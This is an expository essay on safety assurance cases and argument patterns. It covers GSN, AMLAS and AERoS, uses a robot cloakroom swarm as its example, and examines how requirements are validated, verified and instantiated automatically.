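# Safety argument patterns for emergent behaviour

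## Assurance cases, argument patterns and emergent behaviour

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. Companies write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, and regulations require them in several of these industries. An argument pattern is a reusable argument structure with blanks for the details of a particular system. Most published patterns suit systems that engineers can break down by function or hazard. A robot swarm is harder to break down this way because much of its behaviour, good and bad, arises from interactions between the robots.

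### Why test results need an argument

Safety cases were developed in response to accidents. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety rules existed before Piper Alpha and people had not simply ignored safety, but Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that the designers and operators had never shown that they had thought it through systematically. Until then, regulators had mostly written construction codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to explain in its own words why its system is safe enough.

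A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and often found hundreds of pages of failure analysis with almost no explanation of how the analysis related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess the argument. He calls an argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without an argument "unexplained". For example, if a medical pump delivers the right dose in a thousand trials, someone still has to argue that the trials resembled use on a ward and that a wrong dose is the main way the pump could hurt a patient.

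Kelly also insists on two qualifications that are easy to skip. A safety case is about *acceptable* safety, since nobody can achieve the absolute kind, and it is about a particular context, since almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one. (His example is a house-brick.)

The same reasoning now applies to driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must still test their systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists simulation, track tests and road tests alongside the documented case. But in March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts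 relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. A GSN diagram consists of a few kinds of boxes joined by arrows. Hawkins works through a small example for an insulin infusion pump.

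The top goal, GSN's name for a claim, is that the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use. Several of these terms are open to interpretation, so Hawkins attaches a context to each. One context identifies the pump by its design document. Another defines "adequately safe" to mean that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable. A third defines "routine use" as use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines.

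Below the goal is a strategy, which briefly describes how the claim is broken down into the claims beneath it. Here the strategy is to address each hazard in the pump's hazard log in turn. The log has three entries, so there are three smaller goals, each a claim that the makers have adequately addressed one risk: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, or infection. Engineers keep splitting such claims until a document can support each one directly. In GSN, the element that points to the document is called a solution. A set of test results therefore appears as a solution at the bottom of a branch, and every box above it helps connect the results to the claim at the top.

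Two further elements are assumptions and justifications. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, for example that the team has found all credible hazards. A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as a standard that permits the strategy. A hollow diamond under a goal marks that part of the argument as not yet developed.

In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), arrows from a larger goal to the smaller goals supporting it represent the assertion that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one is too. That assertion can be wrong even when every claim in the diagram is true. Hawkins includes such a case in his example. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react allergically to the materials, but the hazard log has no entry for allergy, so all three smaller goals could hold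 and a patient could still come to harm.

A specific reason like this one to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them is called a defeater. Hawkins adds allergy to the log, but because a log that lacked one hazard may lack others, he also calls for a separate argument about how the team compiled it and a way of reporting new hazards once hospitals use the pump. In GSN, an assurance claim point marks where a separate argument for confidence joins the main one. None of this notation makes a case sound, and SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts. Critics of safety cases worry that authors who start from the desired conclusion will look mainly for support.

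### Patterns: arguments with blanks

Safety engineers were reusing arguments long before anyone proposed a method for it, by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid (1997) proposed replacing this habit with documented patterns. They described the problems with copying at more length in a companion text, *Safety Case Patterns*. An engineer who copies an old argument may also copy assumptions that no longer hold. If the old argument turns out to be faulty, nobody can tell which other projects have inherited the fault. And when experienced people leave, the organisation loses their knowledge of what made an argument convincing.

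Kelly and McDermid took the idea of a pattern from software design, where programmers had borrowed it from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander tried to write down what makes, say, one courtyard pleasant and another lifeless, so that other architects could use the principle without copying the courtyard. Kelly and McDermid wanted to do the same for arguments that had already convinced people.

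In one of their patterns, the top goal is "{System X} is Safe", where the curly brackets mark a blank. The strategy is to argue that each safety-related function of the system is safe, so the goal below the strategy is "{Function Y} is safe", and a symbol on the arrow means "repeat once for each function". Instantiating a pattern means filling its blanks with the claims, documents and results of one system. For the pump, an engineer would write the pump's name in the top goal and make one copy of the lower goal for dosing, one for the alarm, and so on.

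The pattern has another branch, which is the important one for a swarm. Individually safe functions do not make a safe system if they interfere with each other, so the engineer must also support the claim that either the functions do not interact or their interactions are not hazardous. The pattern does not provide the evidence for this claim.

That division of labour is typical. Another of Kelly and McDermid's patterns, for arguing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, leaves six kinds of goal undeveloped after an engineer applies it. One is the claim that the cost of reducing a given risk any further would be disproportionate. A completed template can therefore look finished even when its hardest claims have no supporting argument or evidence.

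Kelly and McDermid therefore hold that a pattern needs a written description as well as a diagram. The description covers the pattern's purpose, the conditions under which it applies, the work that remains after it is used, and the known pitfalls. SCSC's standard still includes this requirement. The description makes inappropriate reuse easier to see, provided someone checks. For instance, the risk-reduction pattern applies only where people accept the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, and it has a slot for a definition of "disproportionate". A team without such a definition would have to leave the slot blank, whereas a pasted paragraph could hide the omission. Nearly three decades later, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the same reasons for using patterns: they save effort, spread good practice, and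 reduce the risk of using an argument where it does not apply. Kelly and McDermid expected these benefits based on experience with safety cases, but their companion text contains no measurement of effort saved or errors caught.

### Emergent behaviour and the cloakroom swarm

Emergent behaviour is system behaviour that arises from the parts' interactions with each other and their environment, and is not in any single part's specification. Robot swarms depend on it, because their designers write rules for the individual robot and hope that the group will do something useful.

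The running example from here on is a cloakroom, the case study in *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The paper adapts AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, into a process for assuring swarms, also called AERoS. Robots take jackets from people at an event, store them in small box-like containers and bring them back. Events have 50 to 10,000 attendees, and the robots cross public space between the collection and delivery points. Each robot senses its surroundings with cameras and laser distance sensors, and learns the approximate position and state of nearby robots over Bluetooth. No robot has an overview of the room. An operator chooses the number of robots and their maximum speed.

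In this setting, testing one robot establishes fairly little. Some safety requirements apply to each robot individually. For example, a robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of an attendee, which an engineer can check with one robot and one volunteer. Other requirements apply to the group. In fault-free operation, the robots must collectively come within two metres of a human fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. A robot that did so once in that time would seem harmless when tested alone, but twenty such robots would exceed the limit.

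A tester cannot multiply one robot's figure by the size of the swarm, because the robots change each other's behaviour. A robot may swerve towards a person while avoiding another robot, which would not happen if it were the only robot in the room. How often this happens depends on the number of robots, the layout and the crowd.

Faults spread in a similar way. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how one robot's failure can pass through its neighbours and become a swarm-level hazard, and they give blocked critical paths as a hazard in the cloakroom. Suppose a robot's motor dies in a narrow passage. The robot behind detects an obstacle and stops, as it should, and so does the next. Soon the passage is impassable, even though every robot except one has worked correctly. The AERoS team warn that a chain of events like this is a simplification, and that engineers may struggle to separate the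 actual sequence into distinct events and causes.

The function-by-function pattern is difficult to apply to a robot swarm. An engineer cannot claim that the robots are independent, because the swarm works only through their interaction. The safety argument then depends entirely on the claim that the interactions are not hazardous, which the pattern does not help to support.

Abeywickrama and colleagues note that existing standards for autonomous systems rest, explicitly or implicitly, on the V-model of development, in which a team moves from requirements through design to implementation and then tests the result before deployment. They think this model is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour. They give little argument for this, but one reason may be that the V-model works well when designers can divide a requirement on the whole system into requirements on its parts. It is not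 clear how to divide "keep the passages clear" into requirements on individual robots that, if all met, would keep the passages clear. The team itself describes finding individual rules that produce the desired group behaviour as the central difficulty of swarm design. Still, AERoS also runs from requirements to deployment, with more loops back to earlier stages, so it may differ less from the V-model than this criticism suggests.

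Their complaint about robot standards seems firmer to me than to need much defence.

ISO 13482, for service robots, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, cover the safety of individual robots but not of swarms. A manufacturer could meet these standards with every robot it ships and still have no evidence that fifty of them are safe together in one room.

### Validation and verification

Validating safety requirements means showing that a system that met them would be safe, while verification means showing that the system does meet them. AERoS has a separate activity for each, far apart in the process, and evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other.

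One requirement for the cloakroom swarm is that, at any given time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than ten seconds. Engineers verify this by running the swarm, or analysing a model of it, and counting the stationary robots. If they deploy 100 robots and never find more than nine stationary, the swarm has met the requirement, even if all nine are standing in front of the same emergency exit. A companion requirement obliges every robot outside the delivery site to move at least every 100 seconds, but the nine could still block the exit for a minute and a half, move slightly, and block it again. Validation has to establish whether 10% is the right limit and whether a percentage is the right kind of limit at all, because counting stationary robots can't answer either question.

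Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to validate requirements. Domain experts can review them and judge whether they would deliver the intended safety, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys them and observe its behaviour in a range of scenarios. For the cloakroom, engineers would keep the share of stationary robots below 10% in simulation and check for blocked exits.

Engineers also commonly use simulation for verification, and they can use the same software and virtual room as for validation, which makes the two easy to confuse. In verification, they run the swarm they have designed and measure whether it stays within the limits. In validation, they assume it does and look for harm that occurs anyway. A report that the swarm "passed in simulation" could describe either, so anyone citing it in a safety case has to state which one the engineers did.

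## The safety requirements argument pattern and how it is filled in

AMLAS, the York method that the AERoS team adapted for swarms, puts validation and verification on separate branches of one argument pattern, so a team using the pattern has to produce evidence for each. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and Paterson and colleagues revised it for their 2025 journal article. The wording of the pattern below follows the article, but the 2021 guidance often explains more fully what an engineer should write in each box.

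### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS concerns one machine-learning component inside a larger system, such as the software in a driverless car that finds stop signs in camera images. Engineers work through its six stages alongside development and return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

In scoping, engineers describe the component, its surrounding system and the environment, and write down the safety requirements that the system's engineers have allocated to the component. In the requirements stage, they turn these into requirements on the learned model and check that the translation is sound. The data stage covers the training and test data, and the learning stage covers choosing and training the model. In verification, engineers test the model on data that its developers never used. In deployment, they install it on the real hardware, test it again and plan how to monitor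 it in use.

Every stage produces artefacts, which are the documents, data sets, models and results that the argument cites. AMLAS gives each artefact a letter. For example, [E] is the list of allocated requirements and [H] is the list of requirements on the model. The last task in every stage is to fill in an argument pattern with the artefacts, and the six completed patterns together form a safety case for the component.

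The scoping pattern assumes that the system's engineers allocated the right requirements in the first place, and all the rest depends on this assumption. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues do not try to support it within AMLAS, but leave it to the safety case for the whole system, which must include the argument and evidence for it.

### The requirements pattern, node by node

The top claim, G2.1, is that the model as developed satisfies the allocated safety requirements. (G stands for a goal, S for a strategy, C for a context, J for a justification and Sn for a solution.) In Paterson and colleagues' example, the allocated requirements apply to the stop-sign detector. It must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame. The detector must also place each sign within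 1.2 metres of its true position.

The detector's output, however, is a set of labelled boxes on an image, with no distances in metres. Strategy S2.1 is therefore to argue over a translated list of requirements, [H], which is attached to the argument as context C2.1. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues call this a refinement strategy. In the example, one translated requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its reported signs are real, and how closely its boxes fit. Another requirement is that the score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

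J2.1 has to justify the translation. For the detector, it might explain how distances on the road correspond to regions of the image. The 2021 guidance adds that J2.1 should name any allocated requirement that the translated list only partly covers. For example, a response deadline depends on the computer that runs the model, so nobody can verify it on the model alone, and it has to go back to the system's engineers.

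The stop-sign example shows how easily a justification can go wrong. Paterson and colleagues propose to defend the 0.90 threshold by showing that boxes which fit badly enough to violate it would also violate the 1.2-metre requirement. As worded, this would show only that the translated requirement is no stricter than it needs to be. The safety argument needs the converse, that any detector which misplaces signs by more than 1.2 metres would also fail the precision requirement. This is hard to show with an average score, because good results on most signs can offset a few badly misplaced ones. The example is an illustration, not a real safety case, but a reviewer who merely checked that J2.1 contained a relevant paragraph would have accepted the justification.

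One branch of the argument below the strategy is G2.3, the validity claim that the translated requirements are "a valid development" of the allocated ones. Its solution, Sn2.1, points to the results of validating the requirements, artefact [J], and J2.2 explains why the validation method was good enough. J2.2 is easy to confuse with J2.1. If engineers validate the stop-sign requirements in a driving simulator, they defend the figure of 0.90 in J2.1 and the choice of simulator and scenarios in J2.2.

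The satisfaction claim, G2.2, is that the model meets the translated requirements, which are taken as given. Its contexts are the model (C2.2) and the data (C2.3). The strategy S2.2 splits this claim by type of requirement. G2.4 covers performance (measured scores such as precision), and G2.5 covers robustness (how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data). The 2021 guidance allows other types, such as interpretability, where they affect safety.

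An engineer attaches one copy of the verification pattern below G2.4 and G2.5 for each requirement. Besides a passed test, the pattern requires the team to argue, among other things, that the testers worked independently of the developers, that the test platform resembles the operational one, and that the test data suffice to verify the *intent* of the requirement. If the team also uses formal verification (mathematical proof about a model of the component), it must argue that the proven properties capture the requirement's intent and that the model represents the component and its environment.

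Two black squares on the G2.2 part of the diagram are assurance claim points, one for the model and one for the data. Verification results show how the model performed in tests, but Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues also want assurance about how its developers produced it. The argument attached to the model's claim point is that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The argument for the data is that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A reader can follow the main argument from G2.1 to the test results without reading either of these, and so can easily overlook a claim point that has no argument attached.

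The journal article reuses the labels G2.2 and G2.3 for different claims in its data pattern, so citing these nodes by number alone is ambiguous.

### What AERoS changes

The 2021 guidance treats emergent behaviour as something to prevent. It uses the term for component behaviour that engineers could not identify at the level of the whole system. If such behaviour might contribute to a hazard, they must add requirements to ensure it does not arise. Swarm designers cannot adopt this rule in full, because storing and returning jackets is itself emergent behaviour.

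Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore keep the six stages but treat emergence, rather than learning, as the source of difficulty. Instead of training a model, as in AMLAS, engineers using AERoS design the rules each robot follows. They may write these rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them by computer. The data stage also differs, because engineers specify how much data each robot may store and how far it can communicate (2 gigabytes and 5 metres in the cloakroom), and then decide where to test the swarm and what to measure.

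AERoS replaces AMLAS's minimum of performance and robustness requirements with four types of requirement. For the cloakroom, the performance requirements mostly limit collisions, and the adaptability requirements limit how many robots stand still and for how long. Human-safety requirements cover matters such as speed near people. Environmental requirements describe the conditions in which the swarm must still work, such as the slope of the floor, and are the closest to AMLAS's robustness requirements. Because a swarm contains many robots and may have many faults at once, the team also divides the performance, adaptability and human-safety requirements into fault-free operation, operation with faults, and the worst case.

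Engineers derive the safety requirements allocated to the swarm [E] from the system safety requirements [A] and descriptions of the environment [B], the robots [C] and the intended group behaviour [D]. The system safety requirements come from analysing hazards such as blocked paths. The swarm's requirements do not specify how it works, because the room must be safe whether or not any behaviour emerges. Engineers then write the emergent-behaviour requirements [H], which limit measurable quantities such as the share of stationary robots. They validate [H] with an expert review and a simulation, and use the artefacts to fill in the requirements pattern [I].

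AERoS uses the same letters as AMLAS, but some of them stand for different things. [V] is the trained model in AMLAS but a log of design decisions in AERoS, which labels the swarm's algorithm [W]. [N], [O] and [P] are three data sets in AMLAS, whereas in AERoS they are the test environment, the performance metrics and the verification metrics. AERoS later uses [P] again for verification scenarios. An engineer who copied the AMLAS pattern without changing the letters would attach the log of design decisions, instead of the algorithm, to the satisfaction claim.

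Abeywickrama and colleagues print only the first of their patterns, for scoping. They omit the others, including the requirements pattern, for lack of space, saying that the activities for filling them in are very similar. They leave a worked example of the whole process to future work. A limited search found no later publication that fills in the requirements pattern for a swarm. Swarm research still draws on AERoS; for example, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which covers verification and validation, cites it. AMLAS itself does have worked examples, and Paterson and colleagues point to a complete argument for a wildfire alert system and an independent team's safety case for automatic emergency braking.

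### A reconstructed argument for the cloakroom

The argument in the table is a reconstruction that combines the AMLAS requirements pattern with the AERoS artefacts. The AERoS team has not published or endorsed it. Nodes G2.6 and G2.7 are additions, because AMLAS has two types of requirement and AERoS has four. The right-hand column lists what the 2023 AERoS paper supplies for each node.

| Node | Content for the cloakroom | What the 2023 paper supplies |
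|---|---|---|
| G2.1, top claim | The swarm's emergent behaviour satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the swarm [E] | No evidence. The paper names a hazard, blocked critical paths, but does not list [E] |
| C2.1, context | The 28 emergent-behaviour requirements [H] | All 28, as examples |
| S2.1, strategy | Argue over the requirements in [H] | Nothing further needed |
| J2.1, justification | The team chose the requirements by considering the hazards, the available metrics and realistic thresholds | This general explanation, but no reasons for individual limits |
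| G2.3, validity claim | The requirements in [H] are a valid development of those in [E] | No evidence beyond the entry for Sn2.1 |
| Sn2.1, solution | Results of an expert review of [H] and a simulation of 27 of the 28 requirements | A statement that both took place, but no results |
| J2.2, justification | Reasons why this review and this simulation are sufficient | No evidence |
| G2.2, satisfaction claim | The swarm's algorithm satisfies the requirements in [H] | No evidence |
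| C2.2, context | The algorithm [W], with the permitted number of robots and maximum speed | The two settings, without values. No algorithm |
| C2.3, context | The test environment [N], performance metrics [O] and verification metrics [P] | Examples, but no complete set |
| Claim point for the algorithm | The design process was sound, according to the design log [V] and internal test results [Y] | No evidence |
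| Claim point for the data | The test conditions and metrics are adequate, according to the justification report [M], assumptions log [Q] and validation results [S] | Example requirements, but no evidence that the team met them |
| S2.2, strategy | Argue over the four types of requirement | The four types |
| G2.4, performance | The swarm satisfies requirements 1.1 to 1.6 | No evidence |
| G2.5, environment | The swarm satisfies requirements 3.1 to 3.5 | No evidence |
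| G2.6, adaptability | The swarm satisfies requirements 2.1 to 2.7 | No evidence |
| G2.7, human safety | The swarm satisfies requirements 4.1 to 4.10 | No evidence |
| Verification patterns | One copy for each of the 28 requirements | Suggested methods for some requirements, but no results |

The paper sets out a process and does not claim to be a safety case, so its empty entries should not be counted as failures. They do show that a published list of requirements falls well short of a safety argument.

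The most awkward gap is [E], because the validity claim compares the emergent-behaviour requirements with the allocated ones, and nobody outside the team can make that comparison without the allocated ones. For the blocked-path hazard, a plausible allocated requirement (invented here) is that the swarm must keep exits and passages clear. The nearest entries in [H] are the limits on stationary robots, which the swarm could meet while blocking an exit. J2.1 would therefore have to justify counting stationary robots instead of checking where they are. One possible reason is that a robot can tell whether it is moving much more easily than whether it is part of a blockage, but this would only explain why the metric is convenient and wouldn't show that it is safe. J2.1 should then record the allocated requirement as only partly covered, as the 2021 guidance advises, and the engineers would add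 a requirement about location or deal with the exits in some other way.

The team's explanation of its thresholds has a similar weakness. Abeywickrama and colleagues say they considered which thresholds were realistic given the system's specification. This is sensible, since an unattainable requirement is of little use, but a limit that the robots can meet may still be too loose to keep people in the room safe. J2.1 would need a separate reason, such as how much harm a collision at the permitted speed could do.

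C2.2 also needs more care for a swarm than for a stop-sign detector. A trained detector is one fixed model, so naming its version is usually enough to ensure that every test covers the same system. But the cloakroom's operator can change the swarm's size and speed. Suppose one engineer verifies the human-safety requirements with five robots and another verifies the adaptability requirements with fifty. All 28 copies of the verification pattern could be complete, with every test passed, even though no single swarm had met all 28 requirements. The reconstruction therefore adds the number of robots and the maximum speed to C2.2, so that every copy of the verification pattern has to cover the same permitted range.

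For the same reason, the claim point for the algorithm needs more than a description of one robot's rules. The team would have to explain in the design log why they expected those rules to produce the wanted behaviour in the group, over the whole range of group sizes. For a hand-written rule, they might give a theoretical argument or a set of experiments. If they had evolved the rules by computer, they might have little explanation beyond the scores, and the argument would have to depend more on the tests.

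### Filling in the blanks by algorithm

Engineers usually fill in patterns by hand, but much of the work is clerical. *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications* (Denney and Pai, 2015), a report from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an algorithm for filling them in. Denney and Pai implemented it in a tool called AdvoCATE.

Denney and Pai separate the nodes of a pattern into those with a blank, called data nodes, and those with fixed text, called boilerplate. Each blank has a type, such as "requirement" or "identifier". An engineer puts the values for the blanks into a table with one column for each data node. Here is such a table for a simplified cloakroom pattern, in which the three data nodes are "{swarm} satisfies its requirements", "{type} requirements are satisfied" and "{requirement} is satisfied":

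| Attach at | Swarm | Type | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Cloakroom swarm | Performance, environment, adaptability, human safety | (1.1 to 1.6), (3.1 to 3.5), (2.1 to 2.7), (4.1 to 4.10) |

The algorithm uses the grouping in the last column to put the first six requirements under performance, the next five under environment, and so on. The "attach at" column specifies where to attach any rows the engineer adds later. To add test results for requirement 2.1, for example, she labels the new row with that node, and the algorithm attaches the new branch there.

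The algorithm processes the rows in order, each from left to right. For every value, it creates a node, copies any boilerplate that belongs between the node and its parent, and connects them. For the table above, it would produce one top goal, four goals for the types and 28 for the individual requirements. An engineer drawing these by hand might forget a goal or attach one in the wrong place.

Denney and Pai also define when a table fits a pattern. Each value must have the right type, and the number of values must fall within the range the pattern allows. Each new node must have a chain of parents leading back to the point where its row attaches. The pattern must also meet conditions; for example, every loop in it must have a way out. They sketch a proof that if the pattern and the table meet the conditions, the algorithm outputs a correct instance of the pattern, or a correct part of one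 if the table is incomplete.

"Correct" here concerns the form of the argument. Suppose somebody mistypes requirement 2.1 so that up to 90% of the robots may be stationary, instead of 10%. There are still seven requirements under adaptability, so the algorithm produces the same 33 goals in the same arrangement, and the theorem still holds. It would also hold if Sn2.1 pointed to a validation report in which the expert had rejected every requirement, because the report would still exist.

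Incomplete tables can also hide gaps in the argument. Denney and Pai allow an engineer to fill in only part of a pattern, and a data node without a value generally does not appear in the output. If the cloakroom table had no entry for J2.2, the resulting argument could look complete, with no sign that the validation method needed a justification. Denney and Pai's definition of a full table gives a way to detect this, but somebody has to apply it.

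One of Denney and Pai's own patterns shows that even a full check would depend on what the pattern's author made compulsory. The pattern covers translating an informal requirement into a formal one, much like the refinement in AMLAS. Its two subclaims that the translation is valid are optional, so an engineer could omit both and still have a correct instance. The corresponding claim in AMLAS, G2.3, is compulsory, which seems the better choice for a swarm, where much depends on whether the measurable limits capture the hazard.

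### Generating arguments from design models

Someone still has to compile Denney and Pai's table, and may copy a name wrongly or use an old version of the design. *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2015) avoids the table by taking the values directly from the engineers' models of the system. Hawkins and colleagues were concerned that many real safety cases are what they call "cartoon arguments", which follow a common high-level pattern but lack detail about the system.

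Their method requires a map, called a weaving model, between the blanks in the pattern and the kinds of element in the design models. An engineer might map the blank "{component}" to the components in an architecture model, and "{error effect}" to the results of a failure analysis. A program then goes through the pattern and uses the map to locate and fetch the information for each blank. Where the pattern calls for one goal per component, the program counts the components in the design and makes that many goals.

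Hawkins, Habli and colleagues tried this on a controller that encrypts messages before they leave a secure network. The security policy forbids unencrypted message content from reaching the outside network. For this to hold, two of the controller's four components must be trustworthy: the one that encrypts the content and the one that lets only valid address headers bypass encryption. The program read the design and generated a complete high-level argument, with a goal for each trusted component.

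The pattern also has a goal for how the parts behave together, which is the kind of claim that matters most for a swarm. The goal is that the composition of the system guarantees that the system meets its policy. The program completes this sentence by inserting the system's name, which is the only blank. Support for the claim has to come from more detailed patterns, which the example does not include. An equivalent goal for the cloakroom would be that the interactions of the cloakroom robots are not hazardous, and a program could generate it without anyone having studied any of those interactions.

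Generating arguments from models has advantages over filling in a table by hand. If a model lacks the information for a blank, the program leaves the element visibly unfilled, so an analyst knows where to look. When the design changes, engineers can generate the argument again. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues also expect that software could check that each claim has evidence attached and that the cited evidence agrees with the project's data. These checks would catch a cloakroom argument that cited last year's simulation, or the mistyped 90% if the requirements document still gave 10%, but not a limit of 10% that was wrong from the start. Their evaluation shows only that the method is feasible, and they leave larger systems and industrial patterns to later research.

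Swarms pose a further difficulty that better software would not remove. A design model of the cloakroom would describe a robot's sensors, radio and control rules, and perhaps the number of robots. A program could use this model to generate a goal for each part or each robot. But a queue of stopped robots in a narrow passage is not an element of the design, so the program could not use it to fill a blank in the pattern. Engineers could add the queue to a hazard analysis and map the pattern to that instead, but only if someone had already discovered the hazard.

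Hawkins, Habli and colleagues accept that automation has limits, and cite the computer scientist John Rushby's distinction between two kinds of doubt about a safety case. Rushby thinks formal methods can eliminate doubts about the case's logic. Doubts about how well people understand the system and its environment still need expert judgement. These include whether 10% is a safe limit for stationary robots and whether a simulated crowd behaves enough like a real one.

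More recent tools link arguments more closely to evidence, but the validation branch can still be unfinished. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle that includes an argument about avoiding stationary obstacles. A reader can trace that argument to a formal model of the vehicle's behaviour, which the engineers used to establish that the vehicle satisfies the safety requirement. The accompanying validation argument is undeveloped, and *ACCESS* states that the assurance case is not complete.

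## Evidence from requirements

Engineers test the cloakroom swarm against written limits, so a mistake in a limit carries over into every test result that cites it. They therefore also need evidence that the limits are correct.

### From one robot's fault to a limit on the group

In the earlier example, a robot's motor dies in a narrow passage, the robots behind it stop, and together they block the path. To write a requirement against this group-level hazard, engineers need a measurable quantity and a threshold for it. Abeywickrama and colleagues measure the share of robots that are stationary outside the delivery site and set the threshold at 10%.

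They deliberately state such limits for the whole swarm. In their view, a failure condition at that level implicitly captures what happens at the levels below it, so engineers do not have to work out which robot failed first. This is useful because a dead motor, a lost radio link and a dropped jacket can each cause a queue, and the same count would register all three. But the count does not record where the queue is, which is why the blocked exit is a problem.

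For other hazards, the team counts collisions above 0.5 metres per second as high-impact, measures danger to people by speed, distance and number of encounters, and measures crowding by the number of boxes and robots per square metre. It also sets separate limits for fault-free operation, operation with faults ("graceful degradation") and the worst case. The limits for graceful degradation cover which faults the swarm should tolerate and how much worse its behaviour may then become. The worst case is the greatest impact that anyone should have to accept.

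| Type | Fault-free | Half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than 1 high-impact collision a day (1.1) | Less than 0.1% more high-impact collisions (1.3) | Fewer than 2 a day (1.4) |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary (2.1) | Less than 10% more stationary robots (2.3) | Fewer than 20% stationary (2.7) |
| Human safety | Fewer than 10 approaches within 2 metres of a person in 1,000 seconds (4.3) | Less than 10% more encounters (4.9) | Fewer than 20 approaches in 1,000 seconds (4.10) |

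Similar limits apply when 10% of the robots lose all communication. The published lists do not label each entry with its condition, so the arrangement above is based on each entry's wording and, for 2.1 and 2.7, its position in the list.

### Checking a sample of the limits

Requirements 2.1 and 2.7 have the same wording, including the note that defines "stationary", except that 2.1 requires fewer than 10% of the robots to be stationary and 2.7 requires fewer than 20%. Neither mentions faults, so the reader has to guess when each limit applies. Taken literally, 2.7 is redundant, since any swarm that meets 2.1 also meets it. It is probably the worst-case limit, because it comes after the entries for motor and communication faults, as do 1.4 and 4.10, which both refer to faulty operation. But if a tester finds 15% of the robots stationary on a day with several broken motors, the list doesn't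 make clear whether the swarm has passed.

Requirement 2.3 has a different problem. Suppose nine robots out of 100 are normally stationary. An increase of less than 10% on nine is less than one robot, so no additional robots could be stationary, even if half the swarm developed motor faults. That seems too strict to be intended. If the team meant ten percentage points, up to 18 robots could be stationary, which would fit well with a worst-case limit of 20%.

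The collision limits are harder to make sense of. "Fewer than 1" collision in a day means none, and a percentage increase on zero is undefined. If the limit refers to a long-run average of, say, one collision every two days, an increase of 0.1% is one extra collision in about 2,000 days. Yet requirement 1.4 allows a collision on any day of faulty operation. An engineer would have to decide which limit applies to a day with motor faults before running any tests.

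Requirement 1.5 limits each robot's weight to 3 kilograms and its acceleration to "4m/s", which is a unit of speed, so that the force of a collision stays "within acceptable bounds". If the team meant speed, the limit is eight times the speed at which a collision counts as high-impact. If it meant acceleration, the requirement does not limit a robot's speed when it hits someone. The requirement also gives no figure for the acceptable force. Requirement 1.6 lets a robot carry almost 2 kilograms, so a loaded robot could weigh almost 5 kilograms and have about two-thirds more kinetic energy than an empty 3-kilogram robot at the same speed.

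Some entries are conditions of use that no robot's rules could satisfy. One trained person must monitor between 5 and 20 robots (4.5), and the swarm may operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots (3.5). These conditions are reasonable, but the reconstructed argument places them under the claim that the swarm's *algorithm* satisfies the requirements. The operator has to meet them, so they belong in the argument's context, with evidence about staffing and about what happens when a guest leaves the device in a jacket pocket.

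Engineers can also make mistakes when they turn a limit into software. Abeywickrama and colleagues' example of a monitor for requirement 2.1 checks whether a robot's velocity is zero and a counter has reached 100. The limit in the requirement is ten seconds. The two match if the counter ticks ten times a second, but if it counts seconds, the monitor would miss every robot that stood still for a minute and then moved on.

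These are examples in a paper about a process, and most would be easy to correct. The origin of the numbers is a more serious problem. The paper cites work on DOTS, an open testbed for industrial swarm robots, to support its view that the thresholds are realistic, but it doesn't derive any individual threshold. In all three rows of the table, the worst-case limit is exactly twice the fault-free one. Collisions, stationary robots and encounters with people are very different hazards, and it would be a coincidence if the tolerable level of each doubled when robots broke down. The doubling looks more like a convention than the result of a hazard analysis.

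Deriving a threshold from the hazard would start with the harm. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008), in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, do this for a proposed medical system of artificial platelets, tiny machines that would circulate in the blood and help wounds clot. They define a tolerable risk as fewer than one expected accident per million uses, a figure they call arbitrary but not untypical.

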